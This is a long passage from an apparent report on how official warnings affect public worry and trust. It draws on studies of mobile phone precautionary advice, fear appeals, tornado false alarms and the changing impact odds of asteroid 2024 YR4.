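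In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, combined psychological and sociological findings in a framework called the social amplification of risk. They compared news of a hazard to a signal passing through relay stations, such as journalists, campaigners and friends, who can strengthen or weaken it by choosing what to pass on. The public's reaction can then have further effects, such as lost sales or pressure for new laws. Jagiello and Hills give the example of the first Ebola case diagnosed in the United States. Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from about 100 a minute to 6,000, and people soon claimed, wrongly, that it could spread through air, water and food. The framework is more useful for explaining a scare afterwards than for predicting one, because it allows for the signal to be either strengthened or weakened.

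Alarm does most damage when people's response to it is itself harmful. Depositors who rush to withdraw their savings can bring down a sound bank. A household that builds up a week's extra food over several months harms nobody, but if every household does it on the same day, the shops run out and people who could not get there early go without. Officials have good reason to be careful when they talk about banks or supplies, because their words can help cause the bank failure or shortage they describe. Worrying about most speculative catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, does not make them more likely, so the harm comes only from what people do in response.

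### An experiment on retelling

Jagiello and Hills tested how messages about risk change as people pass them on, using a setup similar to the game of telephone. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through social media groups and public places linked to the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, and arranged them in 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy and seven with food additives, which participants dreaded less.

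The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in all, which together gave a balanced account of dangers and benefits. That person then wrote a message for the second person, who read only the message and wrote one for the third, and so on to the fifth. Each chain then split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the four original articles. Both branches continued to an eighth person.

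Coders counted the positive and negative statements in each message and calculated the negative share of the total. This share averaged 74% in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. It rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. Seeing the original articles again reduced distortion to 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, the messages of people who saw them were significantly more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who had not seen the articles. A government that publishes a balanced document after a rumour has spread may therefore correct the facts without making what people say about the risk more balanced.

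Some of these findings are weaker than they look. The comparison of sixth participants in the nuclear chains had only seven people in each branch, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from the articles. A direct test also found no significant difference between the two topics in how the negative share changed along the chain, so it is uncertain whether dread speeds up the loss of good news. Messages about nuclear energy were more negative, but participants' own ratings of its danger did not rise significantly more than their ratings for food additives. The average rise was 13 points on a 100-point scale.

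People who already knew more about the topic changed their minds less, which is a reason to explain a hazard before it becomes news. The experiment did not measure trust in any institution. It also gave most participants only one source, whereas people who hear a rumour about a government statement can look the statement up.

### Mobile phones

The closest precedent for a state acknowledging an unproven technological danger is the British government's handling of mobile phones. In April 1999 Tessa Jowell, the public health minister, asked for an independent review of whether phones could damage health. According to Timotijevic and Barnett's *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (2006), she said there was "no consistent evidence suggesting risk to health" but that it would be wrong to ignore the public's concern.

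The review group, chaired by Sir William Stewart, reported in 2000. It judged that the balance of evidence did not point to harm, but could not say that exposure below the national guidelines was "totally without potential adverse health effects" (quoted in spiked's *The wrong signals*, 2005). It recommended precautions until there was better evidence, including stricter exposure limits, checks on phone masts, less phone use by children and a large research programme. In its response, the government welcomed "measures to reduce public concern". Officials had thus made public reassurance a test of the precautions.

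The sociologist Adam Burgess argued that official precautions confirm vague fears, because people reason that there is no smoke without fire. According to spiked, he saw the Stewart report on mobile phones as both an exemplary review of the science and a political response to public anxiety. His *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution* (2004) also describes selective reporting consistent with social amplification. In 2001 The Guardian advised children to take precautions with phones, but no British news outlet reported an official Dutch finding that there was no evidence of a hazard.

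The Department of Health published two leaflets in 2000, one about phones and one about masts. In the phone leaflet, officials admitted to significant gaps in scientific knowledge. They advised people to keep calls short, under-16s to make only essential calls, and buyers to compare handsets by their specific absorption rate (SAR), a measure of how much radio energy the body absorbs.

Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues (2007), in *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,742 people about the leaflets. Only 15% had seen the one about phones and 10% the one about masts, according to the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme (2007), which funded the survey. More than half (53%) did not recognise any of the government's advice, and 9% knew that it covered SAR values. People linked the advice more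 often with concern than with reassurance, especially if they disliked uncertainty and knew little of what the leaflets contained. Since 85% of people had not seen the phone leaflet, any widespread worry the official position caused must have spread mainly through the press and conversation.

To find out how people interpreted the precautions, Timotijevic and Barnett held nine discussion groups with 59 people in London and Brighton. Some participants had protested against a local mast, and others had never thought much about the matter. Hardly anyone knew that the government had adopted a precautionary approach. When the researchers told them, many refused to believe it, pointing out that masts were still going up and that the government had made billions of pounds selling phone licences.

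After the participants heard the details of the advice, one protester said, "It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns." But the researchers found no sign that the advice had worried anyone who was not already worried. Some of the less concerned participants were reassured, though more about the government's willingness to respond than about phones. Scepticism was one of the clearest reactions. People suspected officials of protecting themselves in case the danger turned out to be real. A mother who had joined the protests called the handling of mad cow disease "a massive cover up" and said there was a precedent for distrust. In her case at least, ministers' earlier reassurance about beef was still making official caution about phones less credible.

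Groups like these can show how people reason but not how common each reaction is. In *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, a 2008 follow-up by Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 173 people in the Midlands and the south of England filled in a postal questionnaire, part of it after reading about the government's approach. For each piece of advice, between 50% and 60% said it increased their concern. The researchers also asked what people thought of precaution in principle and how much they trusted the government to manage the risks of phones. The table shows the average ratings and their correlations with worry and trust, which can range from −1 to +1.

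| What participants rated, from 1 to 5 | Average | Correlation with worry about phones | Correlation with trust in the government on phone risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is worthwhile | 3.76 | +0.43 | −0.11 |
| Precaution is a sign of good government | 2.91 | −0.22 | +0.66 |
| The official advice reassures me | 2.47 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

On average, people valued precaution but found the advice worrying. Those who worried more tended to value precaution more but give the government less credit for it. The correlations in the bottom row are too small to distinguish from zero, so people who said the advice increased their concern were not reliably more worried about phones, or less trusting, than others. This is a reason to be cautious about the headline figure of 50–60%, since people may say in a questionnaire that advice about radiation raises their concern without having become much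 more anxious.

Participants with less trust nevertheless tended to worry more, with a correlation of −0.60. The study cannot show that the precautions reduced trust, because participants rated their trust in the government on the issue of phones before they read about its approach. People who distrusted the government may already have been more worried.

The research programme that Stewart's group had recommended found no link between short-term phone use and brain cancer, as The Engineer's *Phones pose no threat* (2007) reported. A later Department of Health leaflet still advised more research on long-term effects, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified the radio waves from phones as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence.

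### Experiments on precautionary advice

In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether news of precautions causes worry by randomly varying what 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read about "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields around phones and masts. Everyone read that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Some also read about one of three precautions: advice to keep exposure as low as possible, demands to keep masts away from places such as schools, or Switzerland's decision to make some limits ten times stricter.

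People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, although the result for advice to minimise exposure fell just short of statistical significance. Wiedemann and Schütz also gave half the participants a sentence about scientists who saw substantial uncertainty over whether the protection was sufficient, but it made no detectable difference. They suspected that the sentence was too weak to have an effect. Readers seem to have taken a precaution as a sign of danger while paying little attention to the doubt. This might mean that officials can acknowledge a risk without causing alarm if they announce no measures, but the doubt in this text came from unnamed scientists, not a government.

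The first experiment did not measure trust, but a second one, with 84 people, did. This time the precaution was that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Participants who read this did not feel significantly more threatened, but they had less trust that the public's health was protected. The question was whether protection was adequate, which concerns competence more than integrity, so the result does not show that people thought the authorities were dishonest. Readers may have lost confidence because the text made local authorities and the international commission seem to disagree.

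Later studies found smaller effects or none. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment in nine countries. Information about precautions increased perceived risk in some cases, but the effects were weaker than expected and varied between countries. The researchers still found no support for the idea that precautions reassure people. Their analysis focused on perceived risk, so it provides little evidence for or against the fall in trust among the 84 Austrians.

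Three years later, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tested two additions meant to make the messages less worrying. They randomly assigned 1,717 Australians to six groups. One group read nothing, and another read only that current exposure limits were safe. A third also read about precautions such as using a headset, and the remaining three read the same advice with one or both additions.

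In this sample, the precautionary advice did not significantly increase worry. The researchers suggest that the earlier effect may be limited to students, who made up many of the previous samples, or that their own question, about the danger during a phone call, was narrower.

The first addition explained that the advice was for people who were already concerned and wanted to reduce their exposure. It was meant to resolve the apparent contradiction between calling phones safe and recommending precautions, but it had no significant effect. The study did not check whether readers found the new version more consistent. The second addition explained that the precautions worked because exposure falls steeply with distance and a person's own phone contributes more to it than masts do. People who read this rated phone calls without precautions as more dangerous, by about a third of a standard deviation,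 but did not rate calls with precautions as any safer. Having learned that distance mattered, they reasonably concluded that holding a phone to the ear was worse than they had thought. A better explanation of the remedy therefore made the danger seem greater, although officials often hope that offering a remedy will calm people. The study measured perceived danger but not trust.

Worry can also make people feel ill. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 137 people in Germany sat in front of what they believed was an active wifi device, although it emitted nothing. Those who had first read precautionary advice from the German radiation protection agency reported no more symptoms than the others. Earlier researchers had found that an alarming media report about wifi could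 produce symptoms in anxious people. Plain official advice may therefore do less harm than journalists' dramatic versions of it. This fits the idea of social amplification but puts less of the blame on officials.

### Worry and alarm

The British government had hoped that precautionary advice would reassure people, but none of these studies found that it did so on average. This is serious evidence against recommending precautions as a way to calm the public. It does not show that the advice caused alarm, because the extra worry may have been reasonable. Someone who learned in 2000 that scientists could not rule out harm from phones had a reason to be slightly more concerned. The experiments measured whether concern rose, but the researchers had no benchmark for how much concern was appropriate. With hindsight the right amount was probably small, though nobody could have been sure of that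 at the time.

Some worry is also useful. In the 2008 study, worry was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to change how they used their phones, with a correlation of 0.72. If officials want people to follow a precaution, they cannot also count every increase in concern as a failure. For phones, an excessive response would have done little harm, since it mostly meant shorter calls. Few people seemed inclined to go further. One woman in the discussion groups doubted that many users would give up their phones even if heavy use were certain to kill them within five years.

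There is much less evidence that acknowledging a danger reduces trust than that it increases worry. Of the experiments covered here, only the small second one in Innsbruck found a loss of trust. In Petersen's much larger vaccine experiments, openness raised trust but lowered acceptance. People can become more worried about a danger while thinking better of the officials who told them about it, and researchers who measure only worry will miss the gain in trust. The phone experiments, like those on admitting uncertainty, did not measure how much trust a government loses if people discover that it kept quiet.

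### From phones to catastrophes

People choose to carry phones and benefit from them every day, and the feared harm is an illness that may affect some users years later. People would not choose to be exposed to a nationwide disaster or an AI system that escapes human control, and either could kill many people at once, so by Slovic's account either should cause much more dread. Masts may be a better comparison than phones, because people who live near one usually did not choose it. Boehmert and colleagues note in their Australian study that people worry more about masts than about phones, even though a phone exposes its user to more radiation. This suggests official statements about catastrophes could cause more worry than the leaflets about phones did.

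But research on terrorism alerts suggests that a catastrophe can also seem too remote to worry about, and the phone studies cannot show which tendency would be stronger. None of them tested a statement about mass deaths, and they mostly described precautions that individuals or local authorities could take. A government that acknowledges a speculative catastrophe may have no such precautions to recommend.

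Researchers could test such statements more directly by showing randomly chosen groups a real government statement about a possible catastrophe, a reassuring statement or nothing, and questioning everyone again several months later. Asking separately about worry, trust in competence and trust in integrity would show whether the three change together. Asking what people had bought or done would help distinguish alarm from sensible preparation.

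## The view that warnings of unlikely disasters are dismissed

A warning that people ignore can neither build trust nor spread alarm. Weather forecasters have worried for decades that the public will stop listening if too many warnings prove false. Warnings of speculative catastrophes may be even easier to ignore, because hardly anyone has seen such a warning come true.

### Four routes to dismissal

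People may dismiss a warning because earlier ones proved false, because they are frightened but see nothing they can do, because they suspect that officials stand to gain from the scare, or because they are tired of the subject. These reactions look much the same from the outside but need different remedies. Officials who assume that people are tired of warnings will issue fewer of them, but that won't persuade someone who thinks the ministry wants a bigger budget.

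| Reason for dismissal | When it should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier false alarms | After warnings that no event followed, and mainly towards the same source | A correct warning, or a good explanation of the wrong ones |
| Fear with nothing to do | Even at the first warning, among people who take the danger seriously | An action that works |
| Suspicion of motives | When the warner seems to gain from the warning, even if past warnings were accurate | The same warning from someone with nothing to gain |
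| Fatigue | After many messages, even if all of them were accurate | Fewer messages, or a pause |

Real cases often fit more than one row. In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. A nurse there told the meteorologist Jon Davies that people heard sirens so often that they were "tone deaf" to them (*Do we warn too much*, 2011). The weather blog of KATV (2012), an Arkansas television station, carried similar complaints from residents that sirens went off for dark clouds. These remarks fit both fatigue, because the sirens were frequent, and the cry-wolf effect, because most were false alarms. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare places where warnings are frequent but accurate with places where they are rare but wrong.

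Fatigue is also hard to separate from distrust. *Uncovering layers in health risk communication* describes a survey of 510 Australians in which people who trusted the government more were less tired of health warnings, and those who were less tired were more willing to take precautions. Fatigue may erode trust, but it is just as possible that people soon tire of advice from a government they already distrust.

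### How an honest warner comes to look wrong

Suppose a government warns of ten independent disasters and correctly gives each a 5% chance of happening within some period. Each has a 95% chance of not happening, so the chance that none happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Even with correct estimates, then, the government would more often than not see none of the ten disasters happen. It would have to issue 14 such warnings before the chance of at least one disaster passed 50%, or 69 if each disaster had a 1% chance. If the disasters share causes and so tend to happen together, a period with none is even more likely.

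A listener can reasonably trust the government only a little less because of this record. If the 5% figures are right, the chance of ten warnings passing without a disaster is about 60%. If the government is inventing dangers that will never materialise, the chance is 100%. A listener who at first thought these two explanations equally likely should therefore lower their confidence in the figures from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 1), or about 37%.

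Vague wording makes the damage much worse. If officials say only that each disaster "could happen", and a listener takes this to mean an even chance, then on that reading the chance that none of ten disasters occurs is 1 in 1,024. When none does, the listener will probably conclude that the officials are incompetent or dishonest. In the volcano experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, giving a number protected forecasters' credibility when an unlikely event occurred. By this arithmetic, it should also do so when the event does not occur, provided that people remember the number.

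Few people track the accuracy of warnings this carefully. People may also count a warning as false when precautions prevented the disaster, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Field research is therefore needed to determine how much false alarms weaken the public's response.

### Tornado warnings

Most of that research concerns tornadoes in the United States, where the National Weather Service issues many warnings and records their outcomes. It counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms.

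In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). After controlling for influences such as the tornado's intensity and the length of advance warning, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. False alarms may have led people to ignore later warnings (the cry-wolf effect), but casualty figures do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

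In a survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to take shelter. However, they asked about a hypothetical warning, and people may respond differently to a real one.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people living in counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They asked respondents, within a month of a real event, what they had done. Where the official false-alarm ratio was higher, people were less likely to have taken shelter, looked for more information or protected their property.

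One result from the same survey fits poorly with the cry-wolf explanation. On a scale from 1 to 10, about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's ratings. If residents ignored warnings because so many had been false, they would probably have noticed how common false alarms were. Perhaps they had learned from experience without being able to estimate the frequency. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter.

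Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect among more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern states. On average, participants guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true rate did not predict whether participants said they had acted on a past warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. Participants said they felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning. About 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to follow future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess later ones.

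The number of warnings in a county did not predict people's behaviour either, which is evidence against warning fatigue. But counties averaged only about a dozen tornado warnings in five years, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that officials mention every week.

Other studies are just as divided. Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier research on hurricanes and floods found no cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment on winter weather in which fewer false alarms did not significantly increase compliance with warnings. They also cite a study of Nebraska undergraduates in which those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

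Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measured. The weather service counts a warning as a false alarm if the tornado passes just outside the warned area, but someone who saw the tornado probably would not. Results can also differ depending on whether a study measures casualties, remembered actions or intentions, since people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. Nearly a third of Lim's participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and few lived where warnings were usually right. Her study was therefore less likely to detect an effect than one comparing areas with reliable and unreliable warnings.

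False alarms probably make some people less likely to respond, but none of these studies found that the public had stopped paying attention to warnings. In the surveys by Trainor's and Lim's teams, false alarms and demographic differences together explained less than 20% of the variation in who took action. Forecasters also have an advantage over a government that warns of speculative risks that have never materialized, because about one tornado warning in four comes true. But a warning without a date, such as a statement that a severe solar storm is possible, is also hard to prove false.

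### Fear with nothing to do

People can also dismiss the first warning they hear. In 1953, as *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to frightening messages: people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker, or avoided the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when people react defensively and when they take precautions.

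Suppose a government warns that a solar storm could cut off electricity for weeks. According to the model, a listener first judges how bad the power cut would be and whether it could affect her. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences* explains that if the threat seems small, she ignores the warning and gives it no further thought.

If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers what she could do. Her response then depends on two beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, in this case that stored food and water would help. Self-efficacy is the belief that she is able to take the action. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger by preparing. Otherwise, she tries to control her fear, and may avoid the subject, reject the message or tell herself that the danger is exaggerated. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting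 HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists these reactions under "fear control".

In this model, indifference is therefore different from denial. Indifferent people need a reason to take the danger seriously, and advice on storing water will not give them one. A more vivid description should only make matters worse for people in denial, because they already find the danger frightening. A poll on whether people are worried may confuse the two groups, since both can answer no.

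Early evidence supported the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled earlier experiments on messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they also gave people confidence in the recommended action, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not. Witte had proposed the model herself, so it matters whether other researchers reached the same conclusion.

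*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) analysed 248 samples with 27,372 participants and confirmed only part of the model. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better if they said that the recommended action was effective or that people could manage it. Messages without such statements were weaker but did not backfire, although a strong version of the model predicts that they should.

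Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two parts of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Telling people that the recommended action worked made fear appeals more effective, but telling them that they were able to do it made no detectable difference. Messages that cast doubt on the action did not significantly discourage people, though few experiments had tested this. These two large analyses share an author, Albarracín, and many experiments, so they are not independent evidence against the model.

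*Appeals* (2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of health communication, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence: fear appeals work only when people have a strong sense of efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín report an earlier analysis that supports this view, in which strong fear changed behaviour more when efficacy was high, but it was based on only six comparisons.

Neither side has really tested the situation a government faces with a speculative catastrophe. A fear appeal, by definition, recommends an action. A smoker who reads about lung cancer knows she could stop smoking, even if she isn't told how well stopping works. An official who announces that an unprecedented disaster is possible may have nothing to recommend. The large analyses also measured whether people were persuaded, and persuasion can increase on average even if a minority go into denial.

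Most of the experiments also concerned health. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect close to zero for environmental topics. Many studies measured only what people intended to do. A 2024 review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found just one that measured actual vaccination, and in that study the frightening version made no difference. The evidence is good enough to recommend telling people about an action that works, if there is one, but it does not show what happens when there is none.

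### Suspicion of motives

Critics of official warnings often say that officials gain money or power from fear. An agency that handles a threat can ask for a larger budget as the threat grows, ministers can ask for emergency powers, and companies that sell protection can lobby for rules that require it. The American journalist H. L. Mencken wrote more than a century ago that politicians kept the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins so that people would clamour to be led to safety. Critics can also point to the British and American governments' warnings before the 2003 invasion of Iraq about stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found.

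An official's stake in a warning is a reason to check it, but it does not make the warning false. A fire brigade that wants more money may still be right about a fire hazard. Officials often have a reason to keep quiet as well, such as protecting beef sales during the BSE crisis or Canadian tourism during SARS. To support a charge of self-interest, a critic has to show what these officials would gain and lose by giving this warning. Outsiders can also check whether people with nothing to gain assess the danger in the same way.

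Suspicion can make people more worried about a technology rather than lead them to dismiss its risks. In *How risk communication affects public trust in government*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested stories about genetically modified (GM) food on 369 Chinese university students. Each student read one of three randomly assigned texts: a neutral text, an account of the technology's risks, or a conspiracy narrative in which the West used GM food as a weapon against the Chinese people. The conspiracy narrative raised worry to 2.44 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.09 after the neutral text, and increased demand for strict government controls. The plain account of the risks had no clear effect on either, which suggests that a sober description of a technological danger may not move people unless it also describes someone who intends harm.

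In a second experiment, 119 students who had read the conspiracy narrative saw news headlines implying that the government was either restricting or promoting GM food. Those who saw the headlines about restrictions trusted the government slightly more, averaging 3.96 out of 6 compared with 3.64. The difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers measured trust in an unusual way, by asking students how well pictures of one party relying on another matched the relationship between government and public.

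These results do not show that conspiracy narratives reduce trust in government, because Li and colleagues did not compare trust between students who had read one and students who had not. They also did not test an official warning, and the villains in their story were foreigners. The experiments do show that the effect of suspicion depends on whom people suspect. People who think outsiders are plotting against them may worry more and want their government to act, while people who think their own government is inventing a danger have a reason to ignore the danger.

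The second experiment also suggests that people judge a government partly by whether its policy matches the danger they believe exists. Similarly, the British discussion groups on mobile phones doubted official caution while new masts were still going up. People may also disbelieve a minister who warns about a technology while promoting it, even if there are good reasons to do both.

### Explained false alarms and missed disasters

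Supporters of early warning reply that a false alarm need not reduce trust much if officials explain it. At the time of Trainor and colleagues' survey, the weather service had no official way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Without an explanation, respondents disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some described a reasonable judgement about weather that then changed, while others described a mistake with no basis, and one said of the forecasters, "they lied to us". An explanation might lead more people to see a false alarm as a reasonable judgement.

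That is plausible, but the survey gives it only weak support. People who thought false alarms were justified also tended to think they were rare, though this pattern reversed when the researchers controlled for other factors, and they could not explain why. The relief and gratitude that Lim and colleagues recorded are more encouraging, since they suggest that many people are not inclined to blame the forecaster when the danger passes.

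Withholding warnings does not protect trust either. Ripberger and colleagues linked lower trust in the weather service both to false alarms and to tornadoes that arrived without a warning. Forecasters who wait until they are surer will issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to avoid missed tornadoes, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

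This reply is most convincing when people can act on the warning. A family that hears a siren can go down to the cellar, so when forecasters miss a tornado, people die whom a warning might have saved. If a government knows of a possible catastrophe that neither households nor officials can do anything about, its silence causes no deaths, though people may still be angry to learn that it knew.

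## Asteroids: can officials publish a changing probability of disaster?

In January 2025 space agencies announced that an asteroid big enough to devastate a city had a slightly more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Over the next three weeks they raised the figure to about 3%, and within another week they cut it almost to zero. There is no sign that the forecasters lost credibility, although hardly anyone has looked for evidence of it. This sequence would seem to risk a cry-wolf effect, because the forecasters strengthened their warning before withdrawing it.

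### From discovery to all-clear

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Three groups calculate the chance that known asteroids will hit us: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group called NEODyS. All three soon found a chance of roughly 0.05% that this one would strike on 22 December 2032, as Borzych (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, a review for NASA. Further observations usually reduce such a figure to zero within days, but this one kept rising and passed 1% on 27 January.

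The International Asteroid Warning Network, a body of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, has to issue a warning when the chance of an object more than 10 metres across hitting Earth reaches 1%. On 29 January it notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and the group of space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid. This was its first such notice outside an exercise. The UN office told member states the next day.

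NASA also published a short statement on 29 January, giving the chance of impact as more than 1%. The agency pointed out that this meant about a 99% chance of a miss, and explained that other asteroids had risen on its risk list and later dropped off. The following figures come from Borzych's chronology and from later updates that NASA collected under *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

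| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 29 January | 1.3% | – |
| Early February | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | negligible | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | none | none |

The Moon remained at risk for another year. The asteroid had become too faint for any telescope on the ground, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit. But in February 2026 a team found it with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and cannot hit the Earth in the next hundred years. When NASA (2026) announced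 the result on 5 March, it explained that the asteroid's path had not changed and that astronomers now knew it more precisely.

### The Torino scale

The public heard about 2024 YR4 partly through the Torino scale, which the astronomer Richard Binzel devised as a rough equivalent of the Richter scale for asteroids. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 0 means no likely hazard, level 1 means a routine discovery, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain.

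An asteroid reaches level 3 when it has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and could cause local destruction, which in practice means it is more than about 50 metres across. Astronomers estimated at the time that 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres across, and later revised this to about 60. According to the description of level 3, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, as this one was.

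An asteroid's level depends on its size as well as its probability of impact, so a higher level does not always mean a higher probability. Only Apophis has ever ranked above 2024 YR4, according to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*. Apophis reached level 4 in 2004, with a peak probability of 2.7%. It is more than 300 metres across and could devastate a region.

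The scale also indicates who needs to act. At level 1, as The Independent noted, there is no cause even for "public attention". This makes the scale more useful to ordinary readers than a percentage alone, since most don't know whether a 1% chance of an asteroid strike is alarming or routine. Level 1 ratings are routine, occurring two or three times a year, but level 3 ratings are rare. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) estimated that asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once every 5,000 years. If 1% forecasts are accurate, about one in a hundred will be followed by an impact, so an alert like this should come about once every 50 years.

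### Why the odds rise before they fall

When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth fairly narrowly, the estimated probability of impact often rises and then collapses. Many people found it strange when this happened, with the probability going up for weeks before it fell.

Astronomers cannot say exactly where an asteroid will be in seven years, but they can work out a range of possible positions. Binzel compared this range to a long string of fettuccine in remarks that MIT News reproduced. If, as a simplification, the range is a straight line 1,300,000 km long, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it, then the chance of a collision is 13,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or 1%.

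After more observations, astronomers can rule out most of the line. If 420,000 km remain and the Earth is still on that part, the chance is 13,000 ÷ 420,000, or about 3%. The chance has risen because there are fewer places left where the asteroid could be and the Earth is still one of them, not because the asteroid has moved towards the Earth. When the next observations shorten the line again, the Earth may fall outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

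The example also shows why past rises in the probability are no reason to expect another, though someone who watched the odds go from 1% to 2% to 3% might naturally have expected 4% next. When the line shrinks from 1,300,000 km to 420,000 km, the Earth has roughly a one-in-three chance of still being on it. About two in three such asteroids would drop from 1% to zero and the rest would rise to 3%, so the average would still be 1%. If astronomers have used all their evidence properly, today's figure is always the average of the figures that might replace it tomorrow.

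The asteroid's possible impact with the Moon is a real example. Before February 2026, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along the line had a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed through a strip 2,630 km wide, whose centre was about 10,000 km from the best estimate. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of impact was about 4.2%, close to the official 4.3%. The new observations cut the standard error to 720 km and put the near edge of the strip about 20,000 km, or 28 standard errors, from the new best estimate.

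Officials knew that the probability of an Earth impact might climb further. On 22 January Paul Chodas of NASA told colleagues it could reach 4–5% before, he hoped, dropping to zero. Farnocchia's simulations for the warning network in early February showed that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. In its public update at 2.3%, NASA said only that the odds might keep rising or that the asteroid might drop off the list. If the agency had published the simulations prominently, people might have been less surprised by the next increase, but they might also have remembered only the 20%.

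### Two earlier alarms

Astronomers had learned to handle such announcements partly from a bad experience in 1998. On 11 March that year Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028. He thought a collision unlikely but did not rule it out. Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages. The next day other astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which showed that it would miss by nearly a million kilometres. Chodas and a colleague at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also calculated that even the original observations had left practically no chance of an impact in 2028.

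The astronomers then argued in public over whether the announcement had been a mistake. NASA asked researchers it funded to check one another's results before going to the press, and the International Astronomical Union set up a quick expert review of such predictions. Binzel had proposed an early version of his scale in 1995, and astronomers adopted the scale at a meeting in Turin in 1999, when memories of 1997 XF11 were fresh.

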